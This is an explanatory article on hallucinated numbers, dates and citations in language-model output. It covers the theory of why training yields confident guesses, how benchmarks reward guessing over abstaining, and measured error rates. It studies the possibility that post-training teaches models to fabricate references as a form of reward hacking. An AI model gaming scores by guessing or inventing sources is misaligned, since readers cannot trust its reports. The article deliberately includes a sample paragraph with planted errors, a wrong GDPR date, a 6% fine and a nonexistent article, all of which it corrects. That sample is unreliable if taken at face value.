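# Factual errors in AI-generated text: how wrong numbers, dates and citations reach decisions

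## Wrong details and how they reach a decision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of the details are wrong. A *detail* is a number, date, name, quotation or citation that can be checked. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. People have included such errors in policy reports, court filings and scientific papers, where others then relied on them.

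Here is an invented example, a paragraph such as a chatbot might write for a company that asks about European data protection law:

> The General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 25 May 2016. A company must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The most serious infringements carry fines of up to €20 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hartmann and Lindqvist (2021), in "Breach reporting in mid-sized firms", *Journal of Enterprise Compliance* 14(2), 113–131, found that firms with one named officer meet the deadline far more often, so the board should appoint someone now.

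The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, but it has applied only since 2018. The ceiling is 4% of turnover; the 6% figure comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Hartmann and Lindqvist's article does not exist. The 72 hours and the €20 million are correct, but they appear in the same confident sentences as the errors. The paragraph would read just as well with 4% in place of 6%, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the wording.

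### Why a wrong digit reads as smoothly as a right one

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the model computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose the model gives "4" a probability of 90% and "6" a probability of 4% after "€20 million or". It will write 6 in about one answer in 25, then complete the sentence as easily as it would have after 4. Always choosing the most likely token would not eliminate errors, because that token may itself be wrong when the fact is obscure.

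Numbers fit this procedure badly. Developers usually choose tokens to compress text. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that this is a poor way to represent numerals, because their meaning depends on each digit and its place. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three plus a remainder. By that rule, 2018 becomes "201" and "8", and 2016 becomes "201" and "6", so the right date and the wrong one differ only in the last token.

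Training does not remove factual errors. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a model first learns from huge amounts of fluent text that isn't labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but errors remain in arbitrary rare facts, which follow no pattern. This is especially true of *singletons*, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. When a person writes sloppily, readers suspect that the figures may be wrong too, but they can't rely on that hint with a language model because its errors appear in clean prose.

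Small deviations can outnumber outright inventions among factual errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 audit entries that experts had confirmed as hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of them and fabricated attributions 10.2%. These figures cover only one specialty and one set of guidelines. A slightly wrong threshold is the kind of error that a reader with only a rough knowledge of the subject will miss.

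### Three kinds of bad reference, two kinds of answer

An *invented reference* cites a paper, case or report that does not exist, like the article by Hartmann and Lindqvist. A *corrupted reference* cites a real work but gives the wrong authors, year, title, venue or identifier. A *misused reference* gives the correct details of a real work, but the work does not support the claim. A catalogue search will usually expose an invented reference. Detecting a corrupted one requires comparing each field with the publisher's record, and detecting a misused one requires reading the source.

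Corrupted references tend to be correct in the parts people look at. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier tests, which found that models get the title right most often and the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, least often. Volume and page numbers are also often wrong.

A reference with wrong details can be hard to distinguish from an invented one. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One of them has the correct preprint identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but an invented author list and a title with "with GPT-4" added. İlter counts it as fabricated. Another auditor could reasonably count it as corrupted, so the two could report different fabrication rates for the same bibliography.

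Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort misused references into nine categories, including a changed number, a reversed finding and an over-generalisation. In their example of a numeric error, the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, but the citing sentence gives 50%. People made such mistakes long before language models existed. A 2015 review of the medical literature, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated that 25.4% of quotations misreported their source and that 11.9% of all quotations did so in a major way. A count of misused references in recent papers therefore means little without a count from before chatbots to compare it with.

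Whether a statement is an error also depends on where the answer comes from. A *closed-book answer* comes from the model's training alone, without search or documents, and a statement in it is an error only if it is false. A *source-based answer* comes from documents that the user supplied or the system retrieved, and even a true statement in it can count as a hallucination if the documents do not contain it. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) scored eight systems that retrieve legal texts before they answer. For one system built on GPT-5, 5.6% of claims about the General Data Protection Regulation lacked support or contradicted the evidence, including 1.5% that contradicted it.

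A model can also *abstain*, which means it outputs "I don't know" instead of an answer. Whether it abstains at the right moments depends on its *calibration*, the match between the confidence it assigns to its answers and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model assigns 90% confidence to its answers, nine in ten of them are right.

### From model output to decision

The 6% figure can reach a board decision when an employee pastes the chatbot's paragraph into a draft board paper. Nothing in the draft shows that a chatbot wrote it, and a colleague reviews it for argument and tone. The employee may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, while the colleague may not even know that there is machine output to check. Relying on the finished paper, the board of a company with a turnover of €1 billion prepares for a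 worst-case fine of €60 million, when the legal maximum is €40 million. The wrong start date doesn't affect the decision, and the invented article supports a suggestion that was sensible anyway. The error can then spread if a subsidiary copies the passage, or if someone uploads the board paper to another chatbot, which answers from that source and gives 6% with an accurate citation to the board paper.

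Researchers have measured parts of this path for invented references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They counted references whose titles they could not match to any known work, and treated the excess over the level before chatbots as a sign of hallucination. In experiments they cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references a model suggested were hallucinated. They estimate that in August 2025 the share was 0.39% of all references in preprints on the repository arXiv. Many references in a paper never came from a model, so careful authors can't account for the whole drop between these figures.

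Moderation and peer review catch few invented citations. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation, which was not designed to check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after editing and peer review. The two figures describe different archives, so they can't be multiplied to get an overall survival rate. Reviewers may miss invented references because they are often hidden among otherwise proper ones, as *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found in a study of language-technology conferences. İlter notes that later authors draw on the reference lists of survey papers, so an error in a widely read survey can spread further than one in a single empirical study.

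### Why published rates disagree

Published hallucination rates run from below 1% to above 90%. Models and tasks differ, but so do the denominators. OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much this matters. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Three error rates follow from those figures by division:

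| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| responses that were not correct, abstentions included | 33% | 99% |

All three are in use or easy to confuse. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, defines its "hallucination rate" as in the last row. By that definition, a model that is almost always right but never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100%.

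Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five models for computer code and counted references to software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package name mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%), mainly because it declined or returned no usable code on 31.5% of the prompts, and those responses counted as answers with no false names.

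In longer texts, the most important difference is between the *per-claim rate*, the share of statements that are wrong, and the *per-document rate*, the share of documents with at least one wrong statement. (For a chatbot, the document is usually one answer.) OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains that claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and colleagues of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found 4,046 fabricated references among some 97.1 million. About one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, but one paper in 890 contained at least one. By early 2026, the rate had risen to one paper in 277.

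Sometimes the numerator changes as well. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of claims were wrong for the model o3 and 4.5% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The share of responses with at least one *major* error fell from 22.0% to 4.8%. The error rate therefore fell by 65% on the first measure and 78% on the second, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both reductions.

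### From a rate per detail to a rate per report

If both rates count the same errors, simple arithmetic connects them. Let each detail be wrong with probability p, and let the errors be independent, so that one wrong detail makes the next no likelier. A single detail is right with probability 1 − p, and all n details are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

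1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of details are wrong, a report with 50 details has about a 39.5% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^50). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same calculation to tasks with many steps. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

| Error rate per detail | 10 details | 50 details | 200 details |
|---|---|---|---|
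| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with web browsing in five fields, including law and finance. If 1% of claims are wrong, that rate is poor for a long report, though excellent for a single question. For a report with 50 details to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, the error rate must be about 0.1% per detail.

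One error often makes others more likely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors cluster because the tokens that follow a wrong key token are consistent with it. A model that wrongly dates the start of the regulation to 2016 may then miscount the years of enforcement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured this dependence in step-by-step reasoning, which is a different task from recalling facts. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one.

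Clustering changes how many reports contain errors, but not the average number of errors. If 1% of the details are wrong, one hundred reports with 50 details each contain 50 errors on average. If those errors are independent, about 40 of the reports contain at least one. If they come in groups of five, with each group in a single report, at most ten do. The share of reports with errors could be as low as 1%, if every affected report is wrong throughout, or as high as 50%, if no report has more than one error.

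The legal test by Das and colleagues gives error rates per claim and per answer, so we can check whether errors occur independently. A GPT-5 system answering questions on the data protection regulation made 17.9 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If errors were independent, about 24% of its answers would contain one, and 20.1% did. A system built on the much weaker Llama3-8B, answering questions on a civil code, made 6.1 claims per answer, of which 17.9% were unsupported. Independent errors would affect about 70% of its answers, but only 45.8% had one. Differences in answer length explain some of this gap, but 44 of the 77 faulty answers contained two or more unsupported claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small test of 40 document-based answers. Twelve contained a hallucination, and the faulty answers from Google's Gemini averaged four each.

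Two studies reach different conclusions about how fabricated references are distributed, but both can be right. İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in 50 survey papers, 11 of them in just two papers, and concludes that problems cluster. Zhao and colleagues conclude that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few bad ones. The worst paper in İlter's sample has seven fabrications among 336 references, or 2%. That is high compared with the 46 papers that have none, but far below the mostly fake lists that Zhao and colleagues rule out as the main source.

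Because errors cluster, one wrong figure is a good reason to check every other detail in the same report, and a few clean reports are weaker evidence about the next one than the 1% figure would suggest.

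## Theory: why training produces confident guesses about rare facts

Models repeat some falsehoods from their training data, but they would still make errors if every sentence in that data were true. Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which imitates text well must state falsehoods about as often as its training data contains singletons, the facts that appear only once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain, and explain why later training leaves much of the guessing in place. Their article, published in *Nature*, is a revision of a 2025 preprint, and three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI.

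### How much the training data leaves out

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences that each give one person's date of birth. Of these, 800 are about famous people, each of whom appears several times. The other 200 come from obituaries and local notices, and each is about someone who appears nowhere else in the set. How likely is the next such sentence from the same sources to be about someone the training set never mentions?

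The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is the share of singletons, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If one sentence is taken out at random, it has no match among the remaining 999 exactly when it is a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. The next sentence to arrive is compared with 1,000 sentences instead of 999, so its chance of being new is almost the same. The estimate works however unevenly fame is distributed, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of sentences n grows.

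Singletons may be common even in a training set that covers much of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that minutes of public meetings and many ordinary posts contain facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala study a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. They assume favorable conditions for the model. All the training data is true, each document contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt, so it can't be misled by one. The facts are arbitrary, meaning no rule connects them, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help predict the next one.

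Their calibration concerns the model's output as a whole. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up, on average, equally often in real text. This differs from the calibration of answers, which compares confidence with accuracy. The proof then runs as follows for the birthday example:

1. About 20% of birthday sentences in the source concern facts that are missing from the training set.
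2. A calibrated model must give new birthdays at least about as much room as real text does, so about 20% of its birthday sentences state something it never saw.
3. Nothing in the training set indicates which unseen statements are true. For any one person, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.
4. Almost all of that 20% is therefore false.

The exact result needs some allowances. For at least 99% of training sets,

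hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in real text. The third term mainly accounts for guesses that happen to be true, and the last accounts for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points.

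The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, as in Kalai and Vempala's example of sentences about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. If half of such facts are singletons, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it states. The formula works less well for birthdays. If the only falsehoods are the other 364 dates, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the formula guarantees no minimum error rate when the singleton share is 20%. The reasoning in the four steps still applies, but there was no useful bound for birthdays until the later paper.

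In general, the lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be raised much, because a simple program described by Kalai and Vempala is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the singleton share. The program memorises the training facts and fills the remaining share of its output with random unseen statements.

### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai and colleagues start from a different task: deciding whether a given text is valid. Their imaginary test consists half of real texts, all of them valid, and half of errors drawn at random from a set of plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to label a text "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. With |V| for the number of valid texts, they prove that

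generation error ≥ 2 × test error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold with the probability of those texts in real writing.

The factor of two comes from considering the two possible mistakes separately. If the model rates a false text as valid, it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate. The other mistake is to rate a true text as invalid. The model can give each such text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model must give texts at or below the 1/|E| threshold the same total probability as they have in real text, so false texts receive whatever the true ones there don't.

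Generating true text is therefore at least as hard as recognising it, apart from the two correction terms. For a birthday missing from the training set, no classifier can beat a coin toss, so its test error is one half. Doubling that gives one, so nearly every birthday the model supplies in such cases is wrong.

Base models have a small δ because training optimizes their predictions. If the probabilities above the threshold were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would improve those predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it has a large δ because its outputs don't match real text.

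For arbitrary facts with prompts and abstentions, the general theorem leads to a new version of the singleton bound. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and the wrong answers are counted for the question that has fewest. Take birthdays again, with a singleton share of 20%. The second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point. With a billion examples the third term is also about half a point, which leaves a floor of 18.9% before miscalibration. With a million examples it is 11.8 points, and the floor drops to 7.7%. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also gives a calibrated procedure that comes close to the floor. It memorises every answer in the data, abstains on unseen questions as often as real text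 does, and otherwise picks a date at random.

Some errors don't fit this pattern. Counting the letters in a word follows a rule, but models process tokens instead of letters, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the resulting mistakes to a poor model. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Whether the sentence is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same one with "He", the trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it gets at least half of these completions wrong, however much data it has.

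Invented references, the best-known kind of hallucination, also fall outside the singleton bound. Authors want people to find their work, so a published paper usually appears on a personal page, in several indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few singletons among references and see no statistical reason why models must invent them. They suspect the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store titles along with everything else it learns. Kalai and colleagues likewise note that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper proves it.

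### When a guess pays

After a base model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give helpful answers and make fewer errors. This *post-training* could teach the model to abstain on facts it has barely seen. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this because they score answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. A guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, which is still higher than the score for abstaining. When developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, they favour guessing.

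Of ten widely used benchmarks reviewed in June 2025, only WildBench, which grades answers to real user requests, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an answer with factual errors may score 5 or 6 out of 10, while one that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4.

The remedy they propose begins with an old idea, a penalty for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

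p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The product pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. Answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold. A model that is 60% sure of a date faces these choices:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
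| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Giving t points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive, since it only shifts and rescales the scores.

No single threshold suits every question, because a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, the model can't adjust to it, and a model that often abstains may lose to one that often guesses only because the examiner chose a low threshold. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open-rubric* evaluations, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. They want developers to add these rules to the main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if most of the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

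Their comparison of two OpenAI models shows that instructions can change which one scores higher. In their own run of SimpleQA without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while the older o4-mini, which rarely abstained, got 20.6% right. When told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

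They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the safeguard, each model wrote two answers, judged whether they agreed, and gave the first if they did. Otherwise it abstained. The table shows mean scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Rubric unstated, no penalty | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, error costs 1 |
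|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard raises every model's score when the rubric is stated, but lowers every score under ordinary accuracy scoring, even though it reduces errors. The last column shows the gain from abstaining more fairly than the middle column, where the safeguard had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the rubric made them abstain more, but not nearly enough.

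This experiment tests an incentive for developers. It did not train any model on open rubrics, so it can't show that doing so would reduce hallucinations for ordinary users, who rarely state a threshold. (A later section covers trials of training for abstention.)

A model also has to learn when to abstain, which takes data. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) calculates how much a learner can gain from abstaining on yes-or-no questions when it must infer the rule behind the answers from examples. If the confidence threshold for answering is one half or lower, abstaining gains nothing, because a coin toss is already right half the time. At a threshold of 0.75, abstaining can reduce the shortfall from a perfect score by at most a factor of two, and at 0.9 by at most a factor of five. For some kinds of rule, the gain stays small even at high thresholds. Birthdays are more favourable to abstention,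 because a blind guess is right less than 0.3% of the time.

### Changing how often facts recur

The singleton theory predicts that a model should invent fewer facts if its training data repeats facts more often. Miao and Kearns (2026) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling the repetition. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the singleton share in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

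The hallucination rate rose with the singleton share, as predicted, but only about half as fast. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. However, the singleton share alone predicts the hallucination rate poorly. Miao and Kearns treat the theory as a qualitative guide because the exact coefficients they tried to fit varied considerably with the data and with the type and size of the model.

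They then trained four small transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, on 10,000 invented biographies. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when facts recurred more often.

The theory also suggests that worsening a model's calibration could make it more truthful. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some training examples, which makes the model overconfident about them. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although normal training would have improved it slightly.

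The result did not carry over to every model. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition *increased* hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages brought no improvement in any of the four models. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure is a weak basis for advice about them. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as largely corroborating the theory. It supports the link between rare facts and errors, but the attempt to exploit miscalibration gave mixed results. (Kalai and Vempala were also the paper's two reviewers.)

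### Do models learn to invent references?

If evaluation rewards guessing, post-trained models should be especially prone to inventing references when someone wants to see sources. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study whose hypotheses and analyses he registered in advance. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced.

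Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct reference. He tested three families of openly available models, using the base model and three later training stages of each, which gave twelve versions. Every version answered each question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated reference. This included a real title with another work's authors, but not a wrong year.

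The main finding is about the request for sources. Naboulsi later added three more models under a rule he had set before collecting their answers.

| Estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference | Plain question | At least two citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models, original 12 versions | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models, original 12 versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base models, all 15 versions | 11.9% | 10.1% |
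| Post-trained models, all 15 versions | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Longer answers have more room for references, so one of the prompts asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated references in 45% of those answers, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations, so the request itself matters. Part of the effect arises because an answer with more references has more chances to contain a false one. In the fifteen-version analysis, adjusting for the number of references makes the difference between base and post-trained models much smaller but doesn't remove it.

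Base models look better because they often ignore requests for references, not because they are more careful. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained any reference, compared with 76.3% from its final version. An additional base model, Qwen2.5-72B, did supply references, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for them.

Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed. He expected post-training to raise fabrication most on obscure but real works, where a model can seldom recall the reference and is most likely to make one up. The fabrication rate on those questions did rise steeply, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as much for well-known works. The twelve-version study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen versions the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect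 was slightly opposite to his prediction.

Most of the rise happened by the end of *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or verifiably correct answers, added less. This is evidence against the simple explanation that the reward itself teaches models to fabricate. Models may just learn to comply with requests, including those they can't fulfil. Naboulsi acknowledges that explanation and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

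A separate test shows that a carelessly designed reward could have this effect. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of references, without data on which references existed. It scored the post-trained answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of references. The scores therefore depended almost entirely on the number of references rather than on how convincing they looked.

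The absolute rates are rough. A language model with web search judged most of the references, and in a check of 150 it caught 78% of the fabricated ones. Partway through, its verdicts also drifted towards "fabricated". Naboulsi was the only person who labelled references by hand. In the analysis as registered, before he corrected for false matches to real works, the post-trained models' fabrication rate rises from 31.7% to 57.2% when the prompt requests citations. The rise is large with or without that correction. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system.

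### Signals inside the model

Kalai and Vempala cite earlier work that detected hallucinations from a model's internal values, its token probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. This fits their theory well, because training a base model to predict text encourages plausible falsehoods even if the model's internal values distinguish them from facts.

Naboulsi looked for such a signal in an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, one of the model families in his study, using a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input while the model processes a text. He measured success as the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen fabricated reference above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

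His registered test used a probe trained on 4,026 true and false general statements. It separated new true and false statements of that kind very well, scoring 0.947, but scored 0.434 on references, which is indistinguishable from chance. A probe trained on references scored 0.886 on questions it had not seen. A probe for question difficulty scored only 0.522, so the reference probe wasn't merely detecting hard questions.

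The probe can therefore detect fabricated references in this model, but it does not detect a general signal of truth that a developer could learn from trivia and apply to citations. Its success also does not show that the model "knows" a reference is false. The probe reads the reference after the model has written it, which leaves open whether the model recognises a name or title beforehand, when it could still abstain. The result comes from one small, compressed model because Naboulsi lacked the computing budget for the planned 70-billion-parameter model.

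### Abstention, search and the limits of the proofs

Despite the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. A post-trained model can repeat the birthdays it has learned and decline to give the rest. It is then no longer calibrated in their sense, since real text does mention new birthdays, and the bound no longer implies that it must hallucinate. They point to GPT-4, where post-training reduced hallucinations and also worsened calibration on a multiple-choice exam. If questions follow the same pattern as the example data, a model that abstains in this way leaves 20% of them unanswered.

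Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model in Kalai and Vempala's setting can't hallucinate if it only produces statements from its training data, because all of that data is true. A model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone won't prevent this. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and correctly state sums it has never seen.

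Computability theory sets a different kind of limit. In some formal domains, such as deciding which statements follow from the axioms of arithmetic, no program can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. Imamura (2026) shows in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* that a program allowed to abstain can avoid every false answer, but then it can't answer every question that the axioms settle. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real models err. It has little bearing on dates and citations, because a program can look up birthdays from any finite list in a table.

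A system that answers from sources it finds by searching can in principle compare each statement with the source and remove the unsupported ones, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such answers must contain errors. The legal systems that Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested still made errors, so the cause must be something other than statistical necessity, for example how the system retrieves or reads its documents. Even with search, a system sometimes needs to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that some birthdays are not listed anywhere, and a model scored only on accuracy still gains by guessing them.

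The bounds can't predict a deployed product's error rate because they describe base models, while people use post-trained ones, often with search. They also depend on quantities that are hard to obtain. Kalai and Vempala use a hypothetical singleton share in their lunch example, and they say their form of miscalibration is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models. If the singleton share is 20% and miscalibration is also 20 percentage points, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and the product's actual error rate on those facts could take almost any value.

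## Tests of current models on facts, figures and references

The proofs can't be used to predict how often a finished product errs, so testers have to measure it by asking questions with known answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, created a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions are based on academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

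### More right answers and more wrong ones

Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining costs nothing.
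- The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions.

The net score follows the rule from the previous section under which an error costs as much as a correct answer earns. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Its share of wrong answers must therefore be about 12%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has one of the two lowest hallucination rates, 4%. It gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2, but also far fewer wrong ones:

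| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | at most about 66% |
| Wrong | about 12% | under 5% |
| Not attempted or partly correct | about 9% | at least about 32% |

The limits for Gemini follow from its rank. If it had answered more than about 66% correctly with so few errors, its net score would have put it in the top three, which are all versions of Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 gives more right answers and more wrong ones because it abstains less. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time and otherwise abstains.

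The better choice of model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score falls from 67 to about 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would score higher than that if it answered half of the questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, and the rate doesn't measure how many questions it answered correctly.

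The same trade-off appears between successive models from one developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Judged only by accuracy, the newer model is an improvement, but a customer who had to correct every error would have more work.

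### A year of progress, with changing yardsticks

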